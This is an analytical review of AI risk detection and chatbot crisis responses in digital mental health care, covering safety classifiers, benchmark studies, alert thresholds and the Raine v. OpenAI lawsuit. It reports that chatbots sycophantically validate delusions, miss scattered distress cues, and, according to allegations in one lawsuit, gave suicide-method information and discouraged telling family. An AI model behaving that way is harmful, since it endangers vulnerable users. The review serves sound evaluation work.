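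Predictions made before treatment have improved, too. Kravchenko, Halvorsen and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of Clinically Meaningful Improvement After Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, trained models on earlier patients and tested them on the 356 most recent ones. The best AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.70 using only what patients reported at screening. Adding genetic data did not improve the predictions.

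### Does a better prediction help by itself?

A more automated tool has had weaker results. Hisler, Young and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating a deep-learning client outcome prediction tool as feedback*, randomly assigned 51 therapists in an English public health service, who treated 2,394 clients in total, to use the tool or work as usual. The model used each client's successive depression and anxiety scores to estimate how likely the client was to improve, and showed the therapist one of five categories, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Its predictions had been right 84% of the time in earlier tests.

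Overall, clients whose therapists had the tool completed more activities and opened more pages, but, as in other cases, their symptoms improved no more than other clients' did. Among clients the model predicted would not improve, those whose therapists could see the prediction were more likely to show reliable improvement in depression. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a subgroup, and Hisler works for the company that sells the treatment platform.

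The two trials' results may differ mostly because of how therapists used the predictions. In Stockholm, a flag led to a phone call and a change in treatment. In England, therapists received a prediction and training in how to interpret it, and decided for themselves how to respond. The patients and conditions also differed, so the comparison cannot show whether the therapists' responses explain the results.

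*Study protocol for a triple-blind randomised controlled trial* (Bjurner, Hentati Isacsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter test. The model was trained on symptom scores, homework reports and messages from more than 6,000 earlier patients. The trial enrolled 401 people with depression, social anxiety or panic disorder. Therapists in one group get alerts and a manual for adapting treatment, while those in the other are told they are testing a new style of supervision, so both groups believe they are trying something new. No results seem to have appeared as of December 2026.

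### Who the monitoring misses

Most of these systems work only for people who keep supplying data. Hisler and colleagues' tool made no prediction until a client had completed three questionnaires. With reviews every 10 to 14 days, that probably took about three weeks, so clients who left sooner never got a prediction. Kravchenko and colleagues had to build their model without 525 of 2,668 patients, about a fifth, because their outcomes were missing. If those patients did worse than the rest, the model's predictions for similar people will be too optimistic.

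A service can use missed questionnaires as information. When someone who has answered every questionnaire for a month skips two in a row, those gaps may be more informative than another score would have been. Software that fills the gaps with an average, or waits for the next answer, loses that information.

Models can also work less well for some groups, as the pregnant women's recordings showed. Developers should report results separately by sex, age, language and ethnicity, because an overall accuracy figure can hide these differences. Hisler and colleagues cite accuracies above 80% across countries and demographic groups for their model, which uses only questionnaire scores. Systems that depend on faces, voices or skin sensors can go wrong in more ways, because recording conditions and customs of expression vary as well as the illness.

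How much bias matters depends on how a service uses the prediction. Models such as Kravchenko and colleagues' use social and economic information, so they may predict less improvement for patients who are out of work or had less schooling. A service could reduce inequality by using the prediction to give those patients more of a therapist's time, but it would increase inequality by turning them away as poor prospects.

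Patients also have to agree to be monitored, and many may not. In *The feasibility and acceptability of automated feedback and deliberate practice* (2026), therapists invited clients to have sessions recorded and automatically assessed. Therapists came to accept the system as they used it, but few clients took it up, because they had concerns about AI and whether they could trust it. Monitoring cannot protect patients who decline it, and they may be the ones who find it hardest to confide in anyone.

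Hisler and colleagues did not seek explicit consent from clients, because the research counted as service evaluation and the researchers received only anonymous data. Not asking for consent is easier to defend when a model uses scores the clinic already collects than when it records a patient's face or voice. Wiley and colleagues' model used the sound of the voice but not the words, which protects what people say, but a recording that could reveal someone's depression is still sensitive. Patients should know what a system records, what it infers and who will see the result, and they should be able to refuse without losing the treatment.

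## Can a chatbot recognise distress in text and respond well?

A chatbot can read everything patients write to a text guide, but recognising risk and responding to it are separate tasks, and software can do one well and the other badly. A chatbot may correctly identify a suicidal message and reply with a list of phone numbers that the patient has already said she won't call. Or it may answer every sad remark kindly without asking whether the patient is in danger.

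### How software screens for risk

Developers often split these tasks between two models. One holds the conversation, and the other, a safety classifier, labels the user's messages or conversations for risk. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement in Woebot, a chatbot that teaches skills from cognitive behavioural therapy. The classifier checked every typed message for a clear intention to harm oneself or others, or for recent harm of this kind. If it flagged a message, the system withheld it from the language model and offered the user a list of helplines. Other filters caught off-topic messages and checked the language model's replies before the user saw them.

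The simplest screen is a list of keywords. It is fast and predictable, but it may flag "this essay is killing me" and miss "I wish I could go to sleep and never wake up". A single-message classifier handles unexpected wording better. It converts each message into numbers that represent its meaning, then assigns the label whose training examples are most similar. However, it cannot connect a remark about sleeping badly with one about skipped meals ten messages later.

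A whole-conversation judge, an LLM that reads the entire exchange with written instructions about what to look for, can make that connection. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) compared one such judge, GPT-4o, with clinicians. At least three clinicians rated each of 151 simulated conversations, and the study treated their consensus as the correct rating. The judge's severity rating matched the consensus in 82.5% of cases overall and 77.5% for suicide risk.

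These figures don't show whether the judge's errors were missed emergencies or false alarms, so they are not measures of sensitivity or specificity. The true label is also uncertain. Pairs of clinicians gave the same rating of suicide severity only 65.7% of the time, though most disagreements were between neighbouring levels, such as high and imminent. Vowels and colleagues conclude that the judge was more consistent than the clinicians, but the comparison favours the judge because it was compared with the clinicians' consensus, which evens out individual differences. A single clinician would probably also agree with the consensus more often than with a colleague.

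The verdict on a chatbot also depends on how the labels are combined. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a judge that labels every message in a 20-turn conversation, giving half credit when a chatbot acknowledges distress but underestimates the risk. A chatbot that got half credit for three of ten risky messages and missed the other seven would still count as having "partially recognized" the risk.

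### What Woebot's guardrails caught and missed

In October 2023, Campellone and colleagues randomly assigned 160 American adults to use either a version of Woebot that used an LLM or a rules-based version for two weeks. The safety classifier, which both versions had, flagged at least one message from 20 of the 81 people in the LLM group and 13 of the 78 in the rules-based group.

That is a lot of people for a trial that excluded anyone with a suicidal plan or intention, or a suicide attempt in the past year. Many of the flags may have been false alarms, or the trial's screening may have missed people at risk. The researchers do not report how many flagged messages were concerning, or how many concerning messages the classifier missed, so we cannot calculate its sensitivity or specificity.

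After the trial, the researchers reviewed all 2,207 of the LLM's replies. None broke the rules against giving medical advice, diagnosing, using offensive language or answering off-topic questions. This is the trial's "100%" success rate, but it does not measure missed distress, since the LLM can follow all four rules and still miss a patient in danger.

The review also found four replies that broke no rule but were undesirable. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had typed something in Spanish. The fourth went to someone who had said only that they felt "hungover". Woebot replied that this can mean "having a good time and creating memories", which would be a bad reply to a patient trying to stop drinking.

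The LLM version seemed better at understanding people. Users confirmed that it had described their problem correctly 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the rules-based version. Neither group had any serious adverse events, or any adverse events that the researchers attributed to the software. But the LLM group had only 81 people, so the true rate of serious events over two weeks could still be nearly 4%. All the researchers worked for Woebot's maker, and the language model they used is now several generations old.

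### From single questions to whole conversations

Early tests of general chatbots usually sent one message and graded the reply. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) summarises two such tests from 2025. Moore and colleagues gave several models short messages suggesting common mental health symptoms, including one from a user who had lost their job and asked about tall bridges. On average, the models responded inappropriately to at least 20% of the messages, compared with 7% for 16 human therapists given the same task. McBain and colleagues asked chatbots 30 questions about suicide that varied in how dangerous an answer would be. The chatbots avoided answering the riskiest questions directly, but their answers did not become more cautious as the risk increased.

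Later models do much better when a conversation is plainly about the user's troubles. In September 2026, Vowels and colleagues tested 33 models for K-Bench, using simulated patients who revealed suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse over up to 20 turns. The best models scored above 95 out of 100 for handling risk, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score.

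Nearly every model scored close to 100 for clinical judgement. They differed in risk exploration, which means finding out how serious and immediate a danger is, what contributes to it and what protects the person. The average score here was 79.9, and the lowest was 22.1. Some models could therefore sound supportive without asking the questions that would show how much danger the patient was in.

Peart and colleagues' results are much less encouraging. They worked with three community mental health support workers in London to write nine scenarios involving depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In each, a user spends 21 messages asking for help with ordinary tasks, such as cooking or replying to a friend, and drops five hints of distress, either all in the last message or one at a time throughout the conversation. Two of the support workers decided how strong a reply each scenario required,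 from a gentle suggestion to seek support to putting the task aside to deal with the danger.

The researchers tested six models in June and July 2026. The table gives the percentage of final replies that suggested any support and the percentage that met the support workers' standard.

| Model | Suggested support: hints together | Suggested support: hints spread out | Met the standard: hints together | Met the standard: hints spread out |
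|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 99 | 97 | 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 91 | 68 | 59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 71 | 59 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 100 | 68 | 39 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94 | 57 | 26 | 4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 96 | 31 | 41 | 3 |

Both support workers thought that every scenario called for at least a suggestion of support, so the first two columns are in effect measures of sensitivity at that minimum threshold. Sensitivity ranged from 31% to 99% when the hints were spread out. These figures are hard to interpret without a matching specificity, because a model could score 100% by telling every user to see a doctor.

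A Claude model classified the replies, and the two Claude models tested did best. Bias towards Claude models is unlikely to explain such a large gap, because one of the researchers scored 80 replies by hand without knowing how the hints had been delivered and agreed closely with the classifying model.

GPT-5.5 had the best overall score in K-Bench, but in Peart and colleagues' study it met the support workers' standard in only 3% of conversations with scattered hints. The most likely reason is that K-Bench's patients came to talk about their problems, while Peart and colleagues' users wanted something else and mentioned their problems in passing. Peart and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning, but extra reasoning did not improve the average risk score in K-Bench.

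Developers' instructions may matter as well. Peart and colleagues point out that Anthropic's guidelines are for Claude to volunteer information that a user would want, while OpenAI's are for its models never to override what the user or developer has asked for. The researchers could not test this explanation, but they suggest running the same conversations on one model with two different sets of instructions, which would be inexpensive for anyone building an AI guide.

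The scattered hints resemble those a human guide gets when working by text. A patient who asks for help with an exercise on negative thoughts may mention that she did it at four in the morning, and a week later that she has stopped seeing her sister. However, the support workers' standard is demanding, because it reflects what they would expect after reading a scenario about safeguarding. No human guide took the test. In Hatfield and colleagues' study, therapists recorded only 21% of their patients' marked declines. Claude Opus 5 may already do this better than a busy human guide, but the two studies are too different to show whether it does.

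### Why long conversations are harder

Spreading hints of distress across several messages weakens a model's response, even if the model has access to the whole conversation. In an experiment that Peart and colleagues describe, Liu and colleagues gave three assistants the same suicide-related messages in different forms. The assistants intervened appropriately in 41.7% of cases when they got the messages separately, in 50% when the messages formed a five-turn conversation, and in 87.5% when a single prompt combined them. The combined prompt also told the assistants to consider all the earlier statements, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from that instruction.

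Either way, the result suggests that a separate model could help by regularly collecting everything a patient has said about sleep, mood, safety and other people, and judging it as one message. The conversation model could then concentrate on the exercise.

Models also become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. Kalinich and colleagues inserted statements with and without suicidal thoughts into real therapy transcripts, after 0 to 200 turns. According to Peart and colleagues, models flagged the suicidal statements less reliably the later they appeared. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Digital treatment also lasts for weeks, and if an AI guide starts each session without a record of the last, as ANTIDOTE's chatbot did, it cannot detect a pattern that develops between sessions.

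Indirect language makes distress even harder to recognise. Peart and colleagues cite a test in which DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit statements of suicidal thinking but only 51.9% of implicit ones. In another test, simulated users hinted at suicide in ways that took cultural knowledge to understand. GPT-4o mini referred to the risk in 5.6% of its replies, GPT-4o in 8.3% and GPT-5 in 41.7%. GPT-5 did better than the older models, but it still missed the risk in more than half of its replies.

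A chatbot can make delusions worse by agreeing with them. Models tend to be sycophantic, endorsing what the user already believes. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) attributes this largely to training on human ratings, which favours replies that match users' opinions. It also cites evidence that training a model to be warmer makes it more likely to validate false beliefs. This matters for AI guides because their developers will usually want them to be warm.

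Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that a patient and a chatbot can enter a feedback loop. Suppose a patient says that his neighbours have been acting strangely, and the chatbot replies that this must be frightening. He then describes a plot, and the chatbot, which adapts to what he has said so far, discusses it as if it were real. Each reply may seem sympathetic by itself, but together they strengthen the delusion.

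Safety training does not necessarily prepare a model for this. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) notes that both training and testing often use isolated crisis messages. Most of the tests also rely on invented users. *DelusionEval* (2026) reports that no earlier evaluation of how chatbots respond to delusions used real conversations.

### What happens when the user refuses help

After recognising a suicidal message, a guide has to question the person and try to connect them with help. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested how 17 chatbots handle this. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations that began with a statement of suicidal thoughts. The user declined outside help whenever a chatbot recommended it, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

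All 17 chatbots recommended outside help, nearly always in their first reply, and 73% of the first replies also asked about the user's safety. The chatbots differed widely once the user refused help. On average, Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through 9.94 of the ten refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. The table shows six of the chatbots. "Means" are things the user might use for self-harm.

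| Chatbot | Still recommending help after ten refusals (% of conversations) | Asked about safety (% of replies to refusals) | Advised putting means out of reach (% of replies to refusals) | Recommended help again after the change of subject (% of conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99 | 2 | 4 | 99 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66 | 97 | 97 | 89 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 99 | 83 | 55 |
| ChatGPT default model | 0 | 98 | 66 | 34 |
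| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 100 | 29 | 76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 84 | 2 | 1 |

The persistence measure underrates some of these chatbots because the script stopped counting at the first reply without a recommendation, even if that reply asked whether the user was safe. A good human guide might also ask this and listen for a few minutes before suggesting a crisis line again. Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost zero for persistence but recommended help again in 76% of conversations after the subject had changed, whereas DeepSeek V4 Pro almost never did.

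Gemini 3.7 Flash, by contrast, repeated its recommendation about ten times per conversation, but only around 30 of its roughly 1,500 replies to refusals included a question about safety. Patients would soon stop paying attention to a guide who answered every refusal with the same phone number.

Of the 8,818 chatbot replies that urged the user to get help, only 2% asked why the user was refusing it. Suicide-prevention training for laypeople teaches them to ask about such barriers, such as having called a crisis line before and found it useless.

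The chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support. When a user turned down crisis lines and wanted to keep talking, Claude Opus 5 replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere," and asked about the user's safety. This may comfort someone who feels alone. But a chatbot that only answers messages will do nothing if the person stops typing, while a human guide can phone them.

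In all five product lines that Nepal and colleagues could compare, the newer version was less persistent in recommending help than the older one. The researchers don't know why, and nobody has established how persistent a chatbot should be. The chatbots did adjust to severity somewhat better than McBain and colleagues had found. They recommended help again after the change of subject in 68% of conversations that began with an intention to act and 40% of those that began with a passive wish to be dead.

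### When calming the patient is the wrong response

Comforting a patient too soon can interrupt exposure therapy, just as a false alarm from a sensor can. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) gives the example of a client with a distress rating of 8 who is describing a car crash in the present tense, as the therapy requires. The client describes being frozen, unable to answer a bystander and shaking uncontrollably. The protocol calls for the therapist to ask for a new distress rating and let the client continue. Qwen 3.5 122B, an open-weight Chinese model, instead told the client that they were "currently safe in this room with me" and started a breathing exercise.

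The model seems to have treated a description of past terror as a present emergency. The mistake is understandable because "I'm shaking" could refer to the crash or to this moment. In a digital treatment, the model would also have no information about whether the client was safe or even in a room. Asking for a rating is better because it keeps the exercise going and tests whether the client can still answer. If the client gives a very high number or none at all, the guide can slow down, ground them or stop.

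Peart and colleagues found the opposite mistake, in which models continue a task despite hints of distress. GPT-5.5 put the task aside to address the user's safety in 31% of conversations when the hints came together, but in under 1% when they were spread out. For Claude Opus 5, the figure fell from 92% to 56%. An AI guide could therefore stop an exposure exercise that sounds alarming but is going well, and carry on with a routine worksheet while a patient is in crisis. Developers would need to test for both errors using the treatment's own exercises.

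### How clinicians rate AI therapy sessions

Some researchers have looked beyond crises and asked clinicians to grade whole AI sessions on the scales used for human therapists. In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues tested software made by the British company Limbic. The software adds a layer of clinical reasoning to a general LLM and becomes more active as a conversation moves from open chat to structured therapy.

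According to Limbic's summary, 227 people had an unscripted session with an LLM alone, an LLM with the added layer, or a licensed human therapist. Twenty-two clinicians then rated anonymous transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which covers skills such as structuring a session and helping patients examine their thoughts. Limbic reports that the LLMs with the added layer scored 43% higher than those without it and outscored the human therapists. Participants rated the AI and human sessions about equally.

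This is strong evidence that AI can conduct a competent session of cognitive behavioural therapy, at least in the judgement of raters who saw only transcripts. But these raters could not credit a therapist for noticing that a patient was close to tears. A high average score for technique is also weak evidence of how a system handles the rare session in which a patient is in danger.

Limbic also reports results from 8,920 users of its app. Of those with the most exposure to the added layer, 52% recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. The company did not randomly assign people to these levels of exposure, and patients who do more structured therapy may be more motivated or less ill, so the software may account for only part of the difference.

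*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study with a less favourable result. The chatbot could hold a basic therapeutic conversation but did not consistently apply specific techniques. Most iCBT guides write short replies instead of conducting sessions, and writing replies may be easier for an LLM. Lamm et al. (2026) found initial support for using LLMs to help therapists write such replies, but say the clinical benefit is still unproven.

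### What typed words leave out

All the tests of current models described here used typed conversations. A transcript does not show that a patient hesitated for a minute before writing "I'm fine", or that she was crying when she wrote it. Software could recover some of this by recording pauses and deleted sentences, although a long pause may only mean that the patient was interrupted.

Text also doesn't show who else is present. A woman whose partner reads her messages may describe a happy home, and a chatbot that asks her about abuse could put her in danger. Domestic violence had the lowest average score of the four kinds of risk in K-Bench, at 88.9. A human guide on the phone might hear someone in the background. A text guide, human or AI, would have to ask early whether the patient is alone and whether anyone else can read the conversation. Even then, the guide would depend on an honest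 answer.

Voice and video could supply some of the missing cues, but a model would still have to interpret them correctly. The depression detectors that did well at one clinic and poorly at another show how hard that can be. A fair test would play the model the same words in a calm voice and in a breaking voice, and check whether its response changed appropriately.

Some patients may tell an AI guide things they would hide from a human one, which would partly make up for the loss of these cues. Peart and colleagues cite an experiment in which people talked to an on-screen interviewer. Those who believed it was fully automated reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves and showed sadness more intensely than those who believed a person was controlling it.

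### How often do chatbots cause harm?

Tests can show that a chatbot sometimes gives a bad reply, but not how often patients receive one or how it affects them. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covered 119 articles. Of the 29 empirical studies and reviews about using chatbots for mental health support, 18 graded chatbots' replies to test prompts, and only two examined conversations between patients and chatbots. Six of the seven articles on chatbots and psychosis were theoretical.

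Diel and colleagues found no research establishing whether inappropriate replies worsen users' mental health. Some people may follow bad advice, while others may ignore it. Their review deliberately left out studies of benefits and did not grade the quality of the studies it included, so it cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

Surveys give conflicting impressions. Diel and colleagues cite one suggesting that regular users rarely encounter harmful content. Peart and colleagues describe a British poll from late 2025 in which 11% of people who had used chatbots for their mental health said they had received harmful information about suicide, 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide, and 20% said one had helped them avoid a crisis. Respondents cannot know how they would have felt without the chatbot, and the poll could not include anyone who had died.

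OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users have a conversation each week that contains explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate comes from the company's own classifiers and measures how many people disclose such thoughts, not how many the chatbot helps or harms. In the National Academy of Medicine review *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, co-author John Torous says that researchers have neither a list of the harms AI causes nor methods to measure them. A treatment service is better placed to measure these harms than the maker of a general chatbot, because it knows how many patients it has, collects their symptom scores every week and can contact those who stop replying.

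## What happens after the system raises an alert?

Contacting a patient who has stopped replying takes a person with the time to do it, and software can raise alerts much faster than people can read them. Suppose a patient tells an AI guide at two in the morning that her family would be better off without her, and a safety classifier scores the message at 0.83. The system raises an alert if the developers set the threshold at 0.8 months ago, but not if they set it at 0.9. What happens after an alert depends on who is awake and what the service has arranged for them to do.

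### Where an alert can lead

Software can do three things by itself: pause or continue the treatment, ask a follow-up question, and show a helpline. Each takes seconds and is possible at any hour. Woebot withheld the flagged message from its language model and listed helplines. Patients given such a list still have to contact a helpline themselves, when they may be least able to do so.

A service can also bring in a clinician, a trusted contact or the emergency services. In Koelen and colleagues' student trial, counsellors phoned the students who triggered a suicide alert. They could do this because the trial had the students' phone numbers and staff to make the calls. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot may have only a user's email address, which doesn't tell an ambulance crew where the person is.

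| Route | Who has to act | Time until a person responds | At night, or where no service exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause or continue | Nobody | No person responds | Works as usual, but a pause can leave the patient alone |
| Follow-up question | The patient, by answering honestly | Depends on what the answer triggers | Works as usual, but a "yes" needs somewhere to go |
| Helpline | The patient, then the helpline's staff | As soon as someone picks up | Some lines close at night, and some places have none |
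| Clinician | The clinician on duty | Minutes with an on-call rota, otherwise the next working day | Fails without a rota |
| Trusted contact | A friend or relative | Whenever they see the message | They may be asleep, far away or part of the problem |
| Emergency services | A dispatcher and a crew | Often minutes, if they have an address | Usually available, but police may come as well as, or instead of, medical staff |

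### What a threshold costs

Suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations a week, and 200 of them (0.2%) involve a serious risk of suicide. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity finds 180 of the 200, but it also flags 1,996 of the other 99,800 conversations. Only about 8% of the 2,176 alerts are correct. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them takes 181 hours a week, which is more than one person could do even working around the clock.

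A detector with 99.8% specificity that still found 180 cases would raise about 200 false alarms. About 47% of its alerts would be true, and reviewing them all would take 32 hours. Everyone would be better off, but this requires a better detector. With the same detector, a service can reduce false alarms only by raising the threshold, which also misses more people in danger. If sensitivity fell to 60% as a result, the service would save about 155 hours of reading a week but miss 60 more people.

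A follow-up question may be a better way to reduce the workload than a higher threshold. Suppose the AI guide asks every flagged patient directly about suicide. If this correctly clears nine in ten false alarms, but one in ten of the people in danger deny it, reviewers would have about as much to read as with the higher threshold and would find 42 more of the people in danger.

| Arrangement | People in danger found, of 200 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true | Hours of review |
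|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector, low threshold | 180 | 1,996 | 8% | 181 |
| Better detector | 180 | 200 | 47% | 32 |
| Original detector, high threshold | 120 | 200 | 38% | 27 |
| Original detector, low threshold, follow-up question | 162 | 200 | 45% | 30 |

A low threshold can also delay help for people in danger, because their alerts wait in the same queue as the false alarms. If a dozen alerts arrive together and the true one is last, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each reaches it after 55 minutes. Reviewers may also start to skim after reading ten false alarms in a row.

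Reviewing alerts takes up only part of the staff time a service needs. To answer alerts at any hour, it needs somebody on duty for all 168 hours of the week, even if the alerts take only 32 hours to read. Five minutes is enough to read a conversation but not to help the person in it. If each of the 180 people then needs a half-hour phone call, the calls take another 90 hours, and a more specific detector does not reduce that.

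A clinic has an easier task than the maker of a general chatbot because a larger share of its users are at risk. If 2% were at risk instead of 0.2%, about 48% of the original detector's alerts would be correct. A clinic with 2,000 conversations a week would get about 75 alerts, which would take a little over six hours to read and would identify 36 of the 40 people in danger.

### How ChatGPT handles a crisis

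OpenAI faces the same problem of detecting rare events on a far larger scale. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the task to testing for a rare disease. It estimates that each week 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent.

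ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the 0.15% estimate still held, about 1.35 million of them would show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. Five minutes of reading per person would require roughly 2,800 full-time reviewers, not counting false alarms.

Most of the response therefore comes from the model. OpenAI trains it to direct people to helplines and professional care, and moves some sensitive conversations to models it considers safer. The company estimates that its October 2025 update reduced by 65% the share of replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standards. But OpenAI wrote those standards, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about which replies were acceptable.

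In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that some content had got past its safeguards, usually because the classifier underestimated how serious the content was. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds.

In some cases, people become involved after an alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If the automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the situation, aiming to do so in under an hour. If they agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message that gives the general reason and suggests checking in, but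 includes nothing from the conversation, to protect the user's privacy. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can also get alerts.

This is a real escalation route, with human reviewers and a target time, but it does much less than the student counsellors did. The reviewers contact the friend, not the person in danger, and OpenAI does not describe any check on whether the friend has seen the message. A message sent at night may go unread until morning. ChatGPT may encourage a user to call the emergency services, but the process has no step in which the company calls them. The feature does not help people who have nobody to nominate, and isolated people are among those most likely to need it.

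### Do people use the helplines they are shown?

The most common response to an alert is to show the person a crisis-line number, which most people probably don't call. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that crisis lines reduce immediate risk for people who call, but that few people call when a search engine or website shows them the number out of context.

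Presenting a helpline better may not make people much more likely to contact it. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* reports a randomised trial of a web page meant to make people more willing to contact a helpline. Of the people who saw the new content, 33.1% used a direct link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Older people were less likely to use the link, and people with more severe suicidal thoughts were no more likely to use it than others. A third is a fairly high rate for a link on a web page, but some of those who clicked may have hung up before anyone answered.

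Many people do not expect a crisis line to help them. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* surveyed 74 participants about crisis lines before they tried a tool meant to encourage people to use them. Two thirds had never called one, and the 25 who had rated its helpfulness 1.1 out of 5 on average. Asked why they might not use a crisis line in future, 49 participants said it would not help, 26 said they could handle things on their own, and 17 said they did not want the police involved. An AI guide that repeats the phone number addresses none of these reasons. Nepal and colleagues found that all 17 chatbots they tested recommended outside help, but they set a low bar, counting even a passing reminder that a helpline was available.

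Even when people do call a crisis line, they often don't follow through on the referral it gives them. In one American study, 42% of 654 callers followed through after a national crisis line referred them to health care. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, reports this result but rates the study as having a high risk of bias. *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking* studied a service where counsellors reply by chat, and found that 49% of 247 young people followed through. These young people had answered a follow-up survey, so they may have been more willing to seek help than those who did not answer.

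If a third of people shown a helpline link use it, and 42% of those act on the referral they get, about one in seven people shown the link reach further care. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different countries and different kinds of people. A good call can also help without any referral.

A patient in a digital treatment may be considerably more likely to follow through. In the study of 654 callers, 77% of those already in treatment did so, compared with 26% of the others. Some of that gap must reflect money and motivation, since insured callers also followed through more often, but a patient with a clinician also has somebody to go back to. An AI guide in a clinic could offer to have that clinician phone her, which would be easier for her than calling a stranger.

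### Alerts that patients don't want

The people who most need help from another person may be the least willing to have a chatbot arrange it. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recently had mental health problems and had turned to AI for comfort or advice. Participants with more severe problems were less enthusiastic about escalation in a crisis. Most participants were already receiving clinical care, so lack of access does not explain why they turned to a chatbot. Their most common reason was that they did not want to burden other people.

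A man who talks to a chatbot to spare his sister worry will not want the chatbot's maker to message her as his trusted contact. Ajmani and colleagues found that people turned to AI in a crisis to avoid burdening others, but the 16 mental health experts they interviewed thought contact with another person was essential. The researchers suggest that a chatbot should reduce the immediate danger while making the user more prepared to take a step such as telling someone. This is a sensible goal for a follow-up conversation, but reaching it may take longer than an emergency allows.

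There is little research on the harm that false alarms cause. An unnecessary call may mildly embarrass a patient, or make her feel that someone is looking out for her. A false alarm that brings police to the door could frighten her, expose her illness to the neighbours, and make her more guarded in later messages. The 17 people who wanted no police involvement show that fear of a police visit can put people off asking for help, but not how often police come or what happens when they do.

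These harms depend on the route, so a service should not use the same threshold for every route. The AI guide can ask a patient about safety on weak evidence, because the question takes only a few seconds. A message to a relative reveals something private, so a person should usually review the evidence first. Sending police to a patient's home without the patient's agreement requires strong evidence that the danger is immediate and that nothing less intrusive will work in time.

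### *Raine v. OpenAI*

The opposite failure occurs when a system repeatedly detects danger and nobody responds. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. The details that follow are allegations from their *First Amended Complaint*, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

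The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image Adam sent and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, including 181 with a confidence above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. They allege that OpenAI could have stopped these conversations or sent them for human review but chose not to, although it already stopped requests for copyrighted text. They also allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods and discouraged him from letting his family know.

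According to the complaint, the system gave a self-harm score of 0% to a photograph that Adam sent on the day he died, although the chatbot's reply acknowledged what he intended. If so, the conversation model detected a danger that the separate classifier missed, and neither triggered an alert.

The alleged scores illustrate why a service should count alerts per person as well as per message. A reviewer who saw only messages scored above 90% would have seen 23 of Adam's messages over several months, but not the photograph. A rule that alerted a reviewer to any user with ten flagged messages in a week would have flagged him well before April. It would also save work by letting the reviewer open one case instead of hundreds of separate messages.

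The complaint cites OpenAI's documentation for the claim that the system detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. In the example of 100,000 conversations, a detector that never raised an alert would also be 99.8% accurate.

OpenAI says ChatGPT did respond. According to the company's court filing, the chatbot directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (Insurance Journal, 2025). The filing also says he had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that people he had asked for help had ignored him. OpenAI also argues that he misused the product, since its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation*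 (2025), OpenAI says that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively and that the company has given the court the transcripts.

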